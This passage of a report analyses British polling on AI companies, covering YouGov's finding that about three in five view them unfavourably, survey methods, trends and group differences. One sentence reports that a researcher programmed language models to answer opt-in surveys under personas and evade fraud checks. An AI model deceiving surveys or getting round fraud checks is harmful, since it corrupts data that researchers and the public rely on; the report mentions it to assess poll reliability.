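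Fraud on that scale would distort the AI result less, because false answers affect small percentages much more than large ones. If 5% of a sample are bogus respondents who say yes to everything, a true figure of 8% becomes almost 13%. If the same 5% instead answer a favourability question at random, a true 60% unfavourable falls only to about 59%. If they all tick "very favourable", it falls to 57%.

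Results for young adults need more caution. In a Pew Research Center study, 12% of young people in an opt-in sample claimed to have a licence to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. Pew also reports that the political scientist Sean Westwood programmed language models to take opt-in surveys under several personas and evade fraud checks.

### What a random sample found

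Verian recruits its random-probability panel from randomly chosen postal addresses, much as NatCen does for its survey. Between 12 and 15 December 2025, it invited 5,803 panel members in Great Britain to take an online survey about AI, and 1,427 did so.

Random recruitment does not remove self-selection, since about three quarters of those invited did not answer. Too few non-voters answered, which suggests that respondents were more engaged with politics than average. YouGov's respondents may be even more engaged. In June, 70% of its weighted sample had voted for one of the five largest parties in 2024, compared with 51% of Verian's. About 60% of those YouGov voters had an unfavourable view of social media companies, against about 51% of its other respondents. Reweighting the two groups to match their shares in Verian's sample would lower YouGov's figure for social media companies from 57%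 to about 55%. A similar correction for AI firms would probably be no larger.

Nine in ten of Verian's respondents had heard of AI tools such as ChatGPT, 43% used them at least a few times a week, and 33% never used them. More people were confident that AI made them more productive (43%) than were not (14%). But 74% were concerned about AI being used to spread misinformation, 72% about it replacing human judgement in critical decisions, and 68% about companies using it to replace workers.

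Verian did not ask about AI companies, so its poll cannot confirm the 60%. The closest comparison between the two methods is with YouGov's question, also from December 2025, on whether people trusted AI to give information or recommendations:

| % | YouGov: trust AI to inform | Verian: confident AI results are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 28 | 29 |
| Neutral | 26 | 24 |
| Negative | 42 | 32 |
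| Had not heard of AI tools | – | 10 |

The positive and neutral shares are almost identical in the two polls, but the negative share is ten points lower in Verian's. Verian separately counted respondents who had not heard of any of the tools, and they made up 10% of its sample. The match may be a coincidence, since the questions differ. But we would also expect it if an opt-in panel has too few people who know nothing about AI, or if such people say they distrust AI when asked.

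The two methods point the same way, though Verian's results are milder. Its three-point gap on accuracy is small enough to be chance. Its gap on whether people are using AI responsibly, with 18% confident and 47% not, is far too large to be chance. Including people who are offline doesn't seem to reduce concern. DSIT offered a paper questionnaire to people who could not or would not answer online, and 74% of DSIT's respondents were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate.

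### Wording, neutral answers and context

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question. The best way to measure this effect is to split a sample at random and give each half a different wording. There seems to be no published British experiment of this kind on AI companies, but Verian's poll is a rough substitute. Verian asked the same people about four subjects twice, once about their confidence and once about their concern.

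| % of all adults | Confident | Not confident | Concerned | Not concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AI results | 29 | 32 | 61 | 9 |
| Fair and impartial recommendations | 26 | 27 | 54 | 10 |
| Own ability to identify AI content | 39 | 28 | 59 | 12 |
| Responsible use of AI | 18 | 47 | 75 | 5 |

Asking whether people were "concerned" rather than "confident" raised the negative share by 27 to 31 points. The answers are consistent, since a person can think a chatbot is usually right and still worry about its mistakes. Other differences in wording also contributed to the gap. The last pair, for example, asked about AI "being used responsibly" and then about "people using AI irresponsibly". A journalist could truthfully report either that a third of Britons doubt AI's accuracy or that three in five worry about it.

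YouGov's favourability question asks for an overall feeling without naming a danger, so it is less likely to prompt worries that people did not already have. But the answer options also affect the results. In June, 28% chose "neither" for social media companies and 15% for tobacco. If, hypothetically, the figures for AI firms were 60% unfavourable, 15% favourable, 20% neither and 5% don't know, removing "neither" would raise the unfavourable share to 70% if those people split evenly, or 76% if they split in the same proportions as those who gave an opinion. A neutral option can therefore lower the negative share by ten points or more. YouGov's American survey of industries apparently had no such option, which is another reason not to compare its percentages directly with British ones.

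Leaving "AI companies" undefined could have a moderate effect on the results. For example, a quarter of respondents might think mainly of Google and Microsoft, with 40% of them unfavourable, while the rest think of OpenAI and similar firms, with 67% unfavourable. The overall result would then be about 60%, but a poll that named OpenAI might report 67% without anyone having changed their mind.

Respondents may rate AI firms more favourably if they have just rated tobacco, and less favourably if they have just rated a popular industry. YouGov often randomises the order of its questions. If it did so here, about half the respondents would have rated tobacco before AI firms. If that lowered their hostility to AI firms by six points, the published figure would be only three points too low. Randomising also prevents any industry from always appearing next to the same one, but only a separate question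 about AI companies would remove the influence of the list as a whole.

### YouGov's own AI products

YouGov sells AI research products, including an AI interviewer and Parallax, in which "AI twins" answer a client's questions before human panellists check the results.

YouGov has AI products of its own, so it would presumably prefer the public to feel comfortable with AI, and that interest would favour a kinder result than the one it published. It could also gain from a harsh result, because striking findings get press coverage and an AI company with a poor reputation may be more willing to pay for data about it. But YouGov's business depends on clients believing its numbers, so it would risk a great deal by slanting a public poll. Its AI products are a good reason to check the question wording and the full tables, but little reason to doubt the result.

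### Which claims survive?

A majority of Britons probably do have a negative view of AI companies. For that to be wrong, errors would have to have inflated the 60% figure by ten points. Chance could account for two or three points, having too many voters in the sample for about two, and a 5% rate of fraud for one to three. The largest possible error comes from the tenth of adults who had not heard of ChatGPT or similar tools. If YouGov's sample missed all of them and none had a view of AI companies, the 60% would fall to 54% of the whole public. Several of these errors would have to be near their worst at once to remove the majority, and if the panel is fonder of technology than the public, the poll would understate negative views.

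The exact percentage is less certain. A sensible range for YouGov's question is the mid-50s to the mid-60s, and a different question could easily give a result outside that range.

The broad rank order is the most reliable of the three claims. YouGov compared AI firms with tobacco and gambling firms in one exercise, so a sample that is too critical or too generous will tend to shift all three scores together. An error would have to affect AI firms quite differently from tobacco firms to close the large gap between them. Gaps of two or three points, such as those between AI firms and utilities or social media companies, could still be due to chance.

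## Has British opinion of AI firms got worse?

British opinion of AI firms has probably got worse, although the size of the change is uncertain. YouGov found that 40% of Britons had an unfavourable view in January 2025 and about 60% did in October 2026, but the wording of the question changed in between. Surveys that have repeated the same questions about AI itself show smaller rises in negative answers. Most of those rises came before the warnings about AI that filled the news in September 2026.

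### From January 2025 to October 2026

The nearest earlier result comes from YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies that create* (2025), the daily question of 13 January 2025. Of 5,697 adults, 3% were very favourable to technology companies that create AI models, 15% somewhat favourable, 24% somewhat unfavourable and 16% very unfavourable. Another 30% chose "neither" and 11% did not know. In total, 18% were favourable and 40% unfavourable, a net score of −22.

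This breakdown depends on YouGov's six percentages following the order of its usual scale. The percentages followed that order in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), an American question about AI ending the human race. The first two figures there were 19% and 27%, and a YouGov article confirms that these were the shares who were very and somewhat concerned. If "neither" instead came after the two unfavourable answers in January 2025, the unfavourable share would be 54%, and there would be little change to explain. The usual order is far more likely, because the other order would mean that only 16% chose "neither" for AI companies, while 28% chose it in June 2026 for social media companies, which most people know much better.

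Chance cannot explain a 20-point rise. If the October sample was about 2,000, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/5,697 + 0.6 × 0.4/2,000) ≈ 2.5 points,

or perhaps three points after allowing for weighting. Even if "three in five" was really 57%, the rise would still be 17 points.

If the two polls are comparable, at least a few of the 41% who had no view in January 2025 must have since formed a negative one, and probably many did. Even if everyone who had been favourable had turned against the companies, the unfavourable share would have reached only 58%. If the favourable share stayed at 18%, the group with no view roughly halved, to 22%. Utility companies' rating fell in a similar way in 2021 and 2022.

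However, the polls are only partly comparable. The newer label, "AI companies", probably raised the unfavourable share, because Britons think better of technology companies in general. But in January respondents judged these companies on their own, while in October YouGov compared them with other industries, including tobacco, which may have made the answers more favourable. The two changes may partly cancel out.

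The change in wording could explain the whole rise only if about a third of the people who were not hostile to "technology companies that create AI models" were hostile to "AI companies". That seems too many, because renaming roughly the same firms should matter less than asking about concern instead of confidence did in Verian's poll. A wording effect of 5 to 10 points is plausible, which would leave a real rise of 10 to 15 points.

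### Surveys that repeat the same question

No pollster seems to have asked Britons about AI companies several times in the same words. The best substitute is a series on AI from the Office for National Statistics, which draws its sample at random from people who completed an earlier official survey. For its June survey, ONS (2026) approached 8,710 households and received answers from 3,510 people aged 16 and over. It asked whether they agreed that AI would benefit them:

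| % | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–October 2023 | 32 | 49 | 19 |
| November 2023 | 38 | 47 | 14 |
| August 2025 | 41 | 39 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 36 | 37 | 27 |

The size of the rise in disagreement depends on the starting point. The ONS dates the series from November 2023, when 14% disagreed, which makes the rise 13 points. But ONS research from a few months earlier found 19% disagreeing, which would make it eight points, so the 14% may have been unusually low. Disagreement in June 2026 was still the highest so far.

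Between November 2023 and August 2025, opinion mainly became more divided, as the neutral group shrank by eight points, disagreement rose by six and agreement rose by three. Supporters still outnumbered critics by two to one in the ONS (2025) survey of 3,308 people. Over the next ten months, disagreement rose by seven points and agreement fell by five, while the neutral group barely changed. The ONS gave respondents the same definition of AI in both surveys, and chance would usually account for changes of only two or three points.

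Answers to a second ONS question shifted more. The share who thought AI brought more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. In June 2026, 13% thought the benefits were greater and 43% thought the two were equal. The share answering "don't know" fell from 10% to 5% between August 2024 and June 2026, which could account for at most 5 points of the 13-point rise in the share who saw more risks.

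Between those two surveys, the ONS added self-driving vehicles to the examples in its definition of AI. In August 2025 only 15% of people were comfortable with AI driving public transport vehicles, so the addition may have prompted a few more people to think of risks. It is unlikely to have added many percentage points, because chatbots, facial recognition and the other main examples stayed on the list.

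Ipsos found a similar decline over the past year. In September, it reported that 35% of British adults thought AI was having a positive impact on the world, down seven points since 2025, and that 49% disagreed, up eight (Ipsos, 2026). These changes imply that the two sides were almost level a year earlier, at 42% and 41%. In a separate 32-country survey, Ipsos found that 29% of Britons were excited by products and services that use AI, eight points fewer than in 2025. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in such products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38%.

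Some of this may be a reaction to technology in general. Ipsos also found that 62% of Britons feared that technological progress was "destroying our lives", the highest figure since it first asked in 1997. The figure has doubled since 2013, rising by about two points a year up to 2025 and then by seven points in a single year. Unease about technology seems to have grown faster just as AI spread into everyday products.

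Other evidence, mostly from 2025, suggests stability. The ONS found no significant change between November 2024 and August 2025 in whether people trusted the government to use AI for some of its tasks. In December 2025, YouGov asked people whether their trust in AI had changed over the past year. 24% said it had fallen, 20% said it had risen and half said it had stayed the same. People are poor at remembering their past opinions, so this is weaker evidence than asking the same question at different times. But a collapse in trust during 2025 would probably have produced a gap of more than four points. Much of the worsening may therefore have happened in the first half of 2026.

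These surveys measure opinion of AI, and opinion of AI companies could have changed faster or slower. Still, it would be odd if the companies' reputation had held steady while people grew more pessimistic about AI.

### The warnings of September 2026

YouGov published its October figures at the end of a month of alarming news about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported on 9 September that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, had drawn over 110 million views on X. Coxon accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable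 than people) under human control.

These warnings could harm the companies' reputation more than general warnings about AI, because they came from the companies' own staff. Some readers will have concluded that the firms are reckless. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a calculated attempt to market the technology through fear. These views all reflect badly on the firms, although a few people may have thought better of Anthropic because its researchers could speak so frankly. It is unclear how many Britons saw the posts, because the view count is worldwide.

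The day after the Axios report, YouGov asked British adults whether the same danger was a "realistic" or an "unrealistic" prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). That wording sets a low bar, because someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably call it realistic. YouGov does not appear to have asked the question in the same words before, so the result cannot show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind.

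On 18 September YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which it introduced by referring to "a series of warnings" about AI's risks that week. Coxon's post was more than a week old by then, so YouGov presumably had later warnings in mind as well. Its headline finding that worry is growing fits the ONS and Ipsos results. But people answered the poll while the subject was fresh in the news, and some of the worry may fade.

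By 25 September YouGov was asking about hacking in its question on confidence in AI companies. The public had therefore heard at least two kinds of bad news about AI in the weeks before the October figures: that it might one day kill everyone, and that criminals might use it now. The threat from criminals may affect people's opinion of the companies more, since a data theft is easier to picture and to blame on a particular firm.

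Earlier warnings about AI had mixed effects. Britons became much more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and prominent researchers were warning about extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* reports a ten-point rise over that period in the share who named AI as a top threat to human survival. It also found that 64% wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% a year before and 27% in 2016.

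Opinion then settled. In November 2023 the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety, and newspapers again carried warnings about humanity's future. According to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Both figures were essentially the same as about six months earlier. The ONS figures on risks and benefits were also flat from November 2023 to August 2024.

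So the summit and its coverage apparently had little effect, whereas the warnings of early 2023 coincided with a large rise. One explanation is that the earlier warnings reached people who had barely thought about AI, and the later ones added little. If so, the September 2026 warnings should have had a modest effect on fear of AI, because most Britons were already concerned in December 2025 that it could threaten humanity. They could have had a larger effect on opinion of the companies, because the accusation against the companies was newer than the idea that AI is dangerous. American polling also suggests that people respond differently to such news. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 but hardly changed among conservatives.

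### A brief reaction or a longer slide?

September's news cannot have caused the decline in either the ONS or the Ipsos survey. The ONS finished its interviews on 28 June, more than two months before Coxon's post. Ipsos published its figures two days after the Axios report, and an international survey of that size takes much longer than two days to carry out and analyse.

A longer slide in opinion could explain roughly 12 points of the 20-point rise in dislike of AI firms. The share of people who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose by 13 points in 22 months, or about 0.6 points a month. At that pace, dislike of AI firms would have risen from 40% in January 2025 to about 52% by October 2026. That leaves eight points for the change of wording and the September news together. The wording alone could account for all eight, but its effect could easily have been smaller, so the figures don't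 show whether people also reacted to the news.

Other slow changes could have contributed to the decline. The share of adults who named employment as an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026, according to the ONS. This kind of worry builds over months and persists after news coverage fades. But it has many causes besides AI, and the timing is only weak evidence that it affected opinion of AI firms.

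A brief reaction and a longer decline in opinion can also happen together, as they did with utility companies. Their critics softened after 2022, but most still viewed them unfavourably. Glenday reported that 10% of Britons had a favourable view of energy providers in August 2022, and the figure for utilities had barely risen by June 2026. If opinion of AI firms follows the same course, the share who are *very* unfavourable will drop as the September warnings recede, but the total unfavourable share will hardly move from three in five.

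Repeating the October question with the same wording and list of industries would provide the most useful new evidence. With about 2,000 people in each poll, a fall of five points would be clearly distinguishable from chance and would suggest a brief reaction. A slide of 0.6 points a month would be harder to detect, because opinion would take about five months to move beyond the three-point margin of error. A repeat before March 2027 might therefore show no change even if the slide were continuing.

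YouGov could also measure the effect of the wording by asking half of a new sample the January 2025 question and the other half the October 2026 one. If the two halves differed by eight points, about 12 points of the rise would remain, close to what the ONS pace implies. Because YouGov uses a standing panel, it could also survey the people who answered in January 2025 again. Their new answers would show whether the critics had mostly come from those with no view or from those who used to like the companies, which two separate samples cannot show.

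Official surveys provide a baseline from before September. In 2025/2026 DSIT asked separately how comfortable people were with businesses and with the government using data. If a later survey found that comfort had fallen sharply for businesses but not for the government, then companies' reputation in particular had probably suffered. A fall for both would suggest that people had become more wary of the technology, whoever was using it.

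## Which groups are most hostile, and what are their reasons?

People who voted Green, Labour or Liberal Democrat are probably more hostile to AI companies than people who voted Conservative or for Reform UK, a party further to the right. Adults under 25 are probably less hostile than older adults. Both statements are inferences, because the surveys that compare groups were about either AI as a technology or companies in other industries. The two kinds of survey give opposite results for sex and social class.

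The public's complaints about AI are better documented. Most are about what the technology does, such as giving false information, and fewer are about how the companies behave.

### Party and political values

The June 2026 survey by YouGov shows how each group rated social media companies, which are about as unpopular as AI firms overall.

| % unfavourable | Social media companies | Utility companies | Tobacco |
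|---|---|---|---|
| Voted Green in 2024 | 74 | 71 | 81 |
| Voted Labour | 63 | 66 | 82 |
| Voted Liberal Democrat | 61 | 72 | 85 |
| Voted Conservative | 57 | 54 | 80 |
| Voted Reform UK | 46 | 61 | 67 |
| Men | 64 | 66 | 76 |
| Women | 50 | 57 | 80 |
| Aged 18–24 | 44 | 47 | 68 |
| Aged 65 and over | 58 | 58 | 83 |
| Higher occupations | 65 | 68 | 84 |
| Routine occupations | 48 | 59 | 74 |

Green voters were 28 points more hostile to social media companies than Reform voters were. The sample had only 132 Green and 242 Reform voters, so the margin of error on that gap is about ten points. Reform voters were the least hostile to tobacco, so part of the gap may come from their general reluctance to condemn industries. But politics seems to matter more for opinions of technology firms, because the parties' voters were further apart on social media companies than on utilities or tobacco, where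 the widest gap was 18 points.

Voters split similarly over a tax on work done by AI instead of people. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* reports that between 55% and 58% of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters supported one, compared with 38% of Conservative and 34% of Reform voters. This is weaker evidence, because people on the left may favour a new tax on business whatever they think of AI.

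The British Social Attitudes study *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) looked at political values instead of party. Members of NatCen's random-probability panel rated how beneficial each of eight uses of AI would be and how concerned they were about it, both on four-point scales. Subtracting concern from benefit gives a net score between −3 and +3.

The researchers compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. In this study, authoritarians are people who highly value social order, and libertarians are people who give more weight to personal freedom.

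| Net benefit score | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
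| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Right-wing respondents were at least as positive as left-wing ones about every use. The two sides mostly agreed about the benefits, but the left worried more. For example, 36% of the left and 35% of the right thought mental health chatbots would be beneficial, but 68% of the left were concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right. Left-wing respondents were also more worried about specific harms. Job losses from large language models concerned 48% of left-wing respondents and 37% of right-wing ones. On welfare decisions, 23% of the left and 8% of the right were concerned about discrimination.

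The widest gaps are over policing and welfare, where the state would use AI on people who may have no choice about it. The gap over large language models, the products for which OpenAI and Anthropic are best known, is only 0.1 points. Sippy and colleagues also found that political values, age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills together explained 16% of the variation in people's scores for facial recognition but only 4% for large language models.

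The party gap for AI companies could be much smaller than the one for social media companies if Britons judge AI companies mainly by their chatbots, or just as wide if they judge them as large and powerful corporations.

### Women and older people expect less from AI

Women are more negative than men about AI. In the ONS's June 2026 survey, 42% of women and 34% of men thought it brought more risks than benefits. In April, King's College London found that 18% of women agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 44% disagreed. Among men, 30% agreed and 35% disagreed.

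Greater fear does not seem to explain the difference, since the ONS found that men were just as likely as women to be concerned about each of the harms it listed. But 41% of men thought AI would benefit them, compared with 31% of women. Men were also more likely to think it could raise their income (10% against 4%) or improve their job prospects (11% against 7%).

The gender gap is, if anything, wider among students, who are more positive about AI overall. King's College London found that 58% of male and 38% of female university students thought AI was positive for the UK, a gap of 20 points, compared with ten among the general public. More male students said AI tools had improved their ability to think than said the tools had harmed it (41% against 28%), while more female students reported harm than improvement (46% against 26%).

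Men like AI technology better than women do, but they could still make up more of the critics of AI companies if opinion follows the same pattern as for social media companies. Men were 14 points more likely than women to view social media companies unfavourably, partly because more women chose "neither" (32% against 23%).

The effect of age is clearer. In the ONS survey, 47% of people aged 16 to 29 thought AI would benefit them, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 69 and 16% of those aged 70 and over. But all age groups were about equally likely to think AI brought more risks than benefits. In the oldest group, 63% saw no way AI could improve their lives, but 14% saw no way it could harm them, compared with 5% of the youngest group. Many older people apparently expect AI to make little difference to them. For instance, they have less reason to fear for their jobs. In the oldest group,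 4% thought AI could put their job at risk, compared with nearly half of people under 50.

Older people are also more positive about some uses of AI than younger people. The ONS found that 29% of people over 70 would trust it with medical diagnosis and treatment decisions, compared with 13% of people aged 16 to 29. Sippy and colleagues found that people aged 55 and over were more positive than young adults about cancer detection and facial recognition but more negative about large language models. That makes them more likely to dislike the makers of chatbots. Ratings of social media companies fit this pattern only for the youngest group, with 44% of people aged 18 to 24 unfavourable, compared with 56% to 58% in every older group.

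### Income, education and ethnicity

In the British Social Attitudes study, people on low incomes were more concerned about all eight uses of AI and saw fewer benefits. People with basic digital skills were generally more positive than those without. AI use follows a similar pattern. DSIT surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 75% of people with a degree had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with 19% of people with no qualifications.

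It is unclear which class is more hostile to AI companies. The results above suggest that AI companies would be least popular among poorer and less educated people. But people in higher occupations were 17 points more hostile to social media companies than people in routine ones, and were also more hostile to utilities and tobacco. They may be more willing to criticise any industry.

Graduates also have mixed feelings about AI, even though they use it more. In the King's College London survey, 41% of graduate workers were excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting, compared with 28% of non-graduates. But graduates were also more worried about AI replacing them (45% against 34%), and more expected to need to retrain for another career (36% against 24%). They are more likely to do office work, which current AI does best, so they may have more to gain and more to lose.

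Differences between ethnic groups depend on what the AI is for. In the British Social Attitudes study, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. Sippy and colleagues link this concern to evidence that the technology is biased against ethnic minorities. But on large language models, Black respondents scored about 0.7 points higher than people who were neither Black nor Asian, after the researchers allowed for income, age and other traits. This difference is much larger than the gap between left and right.

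### What people would tell the heads of AI companies

YouGov's AI-led interviews about what people would say to AI companies' leaders are the best source for reasons in people's own words. The AI interviewer questioned 1,263 UK adults between 15 and 30 April 2026, choosing follow-up questions based on each person's answers, with a limit of 12 questions per person.

Software grouped people's answers into 14 themes and described each one, and YouGov's staff added their own analysis. Each theme has scores out of ten for sentiment (how positive or negative people were) and engagement (which seems to mean how strongly they felt). Respondents had no list of complaints to choose from, so the interviews show what comes to mind first.

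The most negative theme was creative work and its ownership, with a sentiment score of 2.5, though only 10% of people raised it. Misuse and online harms scored almost as low, at 2.6, and 32% raised them. The most common theme was favourable, with 53% talking about AI as a help with everyday tasks. The reliability of information was the second most common theme and scored 3.5.

These percentages describe people who chose to talk to an AI interviewer, and could be quite different for the whole country. The opening prompt also mentioned what people would like AI to do for them as a possible topic, which probably encouraged some of the remarks about productivity. The interviews are more useful for identifying complaints than for estimating how many Britons share them.

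Surveys of the whole public give better estimates for most of the complaints:

| Complaint | Surveys of the public | Raised in interviews | Sentiment (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or unreliable information | 81% (ONS), 74% (DSIT) | Second most mentioned | 3.5 |
| Privacy and use of data | 77% (ONS), 69% (DSIT) | 18% | 3.2 |
| Job losses | 69% (King's College London), 63% (DSIT) | 31% | 2.9 |
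| Crime and other misuse | 63% (ONS, cybercrime only) | 32% | 2.6 |
| Loss of control or catastrophe | 75% (YouGov) | 26% | 2.9 |
| Copying of creative work | – | 10% | 2.5 |

The surveys produce much higher figures because agreeing with a worry on a list takes less effort than thinking of it. The gap is widest for privacy, which around seven in ten people chose from a list but fewer than one in five raised themselves. Part of the gap may come from who took part, since people very anxious about their data are unlikely to talk to an AI interviewer. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security.

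None of these surveys asked people who dislike AI companies why they do. People who worry about AI may dislike the firms that make it for that reason, but someone who fears for their job could blame their employer or the government instead. The link is most direct when people object to something the companies themselves do.

### Complaints about the companies' conduct

The use of data is the most widespread complaint of this kind. The ONS found that 77% of people thought AI could lead to their personal data being used without consent. Some may have had criminals in mind, but DSIT asked how far people trusted particular organisations to keep personal data safe. Only 35% had at least a fair amount of trust in big technology companies, compared with 75% for banks and 73% for the NHS. Trust was lower still in high street shops and supermarkets (27%) and social media companies (18%). Many people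 seem to doubt that any business will look after their data unless its main job is to keep things safe.

A more specific grievance is that AI companies take creative work without permission or payment. One man in his mid-fifties or older told YouGov's interviewer that they did this while writers and artists he knew were "barely scraping by". This complaint appears only in the interviews, so it is hard to say how many Britons share it. It had the highest engagement score of the 14 themes, at 7.9, and is probably a strong reason for hostility among a small number of people.

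People also object to how much wealth and power the companies have. In April, 65% told King's College London that the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. In the interviews, 27% raised regulation, governance and corporate power. A man in Scotland compared AI to nuclear weapons and argued that "there's no way we'd allow private companies to have nukes". He objects to private companies holding such power at all, so a company could not answer his objection by behaving better.

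### Complaints about what the technology does

Most worries about information are about AI making mistakes or people using it to deceive. DSIT found that 62% were concerned about people using AI to spread intentionally misleading images or videos. Companies are partly responsible for both problems, since they decide when a model is accurate enough to sell and what it will refuse to make. One woman in the interviews blamed the design of AI assistants, which she thought were made to seem human in a way that encouraged people to trust them.

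A related fear is that AI makes people think less. King's College London asked half its sample about people's ability to think for themselves, and 60% said AI tools were making it worse. Only 27% of the other half, who were asked about their own ability, said the same, so much of the worry is evidently about other people.

People also worry more about job losses in general than about losing their own job. In the same survey, 69% were worried about the economic effects of job losses caused by AI, and 57% expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it created. Among workers, 38% were worried about losing their own job and 55% were not. Among parents with children under 30, 56% of mothers and 43% of fathers were worried about how AI would affect their child's career.

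AI companies sell the tools, but other employers decide most of these redundancies, so some of the public's anger may fall on those employers. When King's College London asked what companies would do with the money they saved through AI, 59% expected them to invest in more AI, leading to further job losses, and 15% expected them to hire people in new roles.

Harm to children and other vulnerable people is part of a broader theme in the interviews that also includes fraud, deepfakes and abusive content. One man feared that criminals could imitate a child's voice to frighten a parent. The surveys in the table cover only part of this theme, cybercrime, which 63% thought AI would make them more likely to experience. The closest figure on children comes from YouGov's June survey, in which 81% of adults thought social media had a negative impact on under-16s. People who remember how social media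 companies treated young users may expect the same from AI companies, but only the interviews provide evidence that they hold AI responsible for harming children.

Loss of control came up in 26% of the interviews, under a theme that also covered military use and other large-scale harm. The people who raised it mentioned it about six times each. Most Britons are concerned that AI could threaten humanity, but many may rarely think about it. Those who raised it in the interviews wanted to tell the companies' leaders about it in person, months before the warnings of September 2026.

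## Why do people use the products of companies they dislike?

YouGov reported on 28 October 2026 that half of Britons use AI every week despite concerns, especially about privacy and trust. Earlier that month, it reported that about three in five had a negative view of the companies that make AI.

Weekly use of AI has probably grown over the past year. In December 2025, 34% of UK adults told YouGov that they used AI frequently, and 37% said they never used it. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 study by Ipsos for the BBC in which 35% used chatbots at least weekly. But 43% of respondents to Verian's December poll already used AI tools at least a few times a week, so the growth may be small. The figures also depend on what people count as AI. Someone who includes Alexa, or the summary at the top of a search page, will report more use than someone who thinks only of ChatGPT.

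As few as 10% of adults could both use AI weekly and dislike the companies (60 + 50 − 100), if everyone who doesn't use it weekly disliked them. If use and dislike were unrelated, the figure would be 30%. Users and critics may therefore be mostly different people. Alternatively, people may dislike the industry but like a particular product, find AI hard to avoid, or think it helps them while harming society.

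### Are users and critics different people?

Criticism of AI mostly doesn't stop people from using it, at least when the criticism is about the technology. In Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI. Of them, 68% used AI tools at least occasionally and 21% used them every day, compared with 69% and 21% of all adults.

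People who use AI for something important don't seem to worry about it less either. One in five adults told Verian that they used AI for legal, financial or personal advice. Of these, 60% were concerned about the accuracy of its results, compared with 61% of all adults, and 75% about it replacing human judgement in critical decisions, compared with 72% of all adults.

If weekly users are as likely as other adults to dislike the companies, 30% of adults are weekly users who dislike them. That share would be smaller if weekly users were less likely to dislike them. For example, if 50% of weekly users and 70% of other adults had an unfavourable view, the overall figure would still be 60%, but 25% of adults would be weekly users with an unfavourable view.

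Many people have mixed feelings about chatbots themselves. In the survey by Enock and Margetts, 77% were enthusiastic about the potential benefits and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% were both. The respondents had unusually good digital skills, so the overlap may be smaller in the whole population.

The contradiction is sharpest among young adults. According to TechRadar's *It's not just you*, 42% of British adults told YouGov that they would get rid of generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) if they could. Among people aged 18 to 24, 55% would get rid of it and 27% would not. Yet the ONS found that 80% of people aged 16 to 29 had knowingly used some form of AI in the past year. If the two surveys are comparable, at least 35% of young adults have used AI and would get rid of generative AI. King's College London found that Gen Z, the youngest adults, were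 more likely than older generations both to use AI regularly and to limit their use of it.

These results weaken the case that under-25s are less hostile to AI companies than older adults are. That case rested partly on their milder view of social media companies, which may not extend to AI.

The explanation fits older people better. The ONS found that 66% of those aged 70 and over had not knowingly used AI in the past year, so most critics in this age group do not knowingly use the products of companies they dislike.

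### Do people like the product more than the industry?

ChatGPT is more popular than AI companies in general, and it also does better than the average AI brand. YouGov's *What do the public make of ChatGPT* gives these net scores among UK consumers who had heard of each brand:

| Measure | ChatGPT | Average AI brand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General impression | 10.7 | −3.6 | 14.3 |
| Willingness to recommend | 10.1 | −6.0 | 16.1 |
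| Perceived accuracy | −4.5 | −9.9 | 5.4 |
| Reputation (trust) | −36.7 | −39.9 | 3.2 |
| Overall index | 5.3 | −4.0 | 9.3 |

ChatGPT's advantage is large for liking and small for trust.

The average AI brand has an impression score of −3.6, whereas the net favourability of AI companies is probably around −45. Some of that gap probably comes from the method. For at least some of its brand ratings, YouGov asks people which tools on a list they see positively or negatively, and anyone who picks neither pulls the score towards zero. But this can't turn a negative score into a positive one, so ChatGPT's +10.7 is good evidence that more people like it than dislike it.

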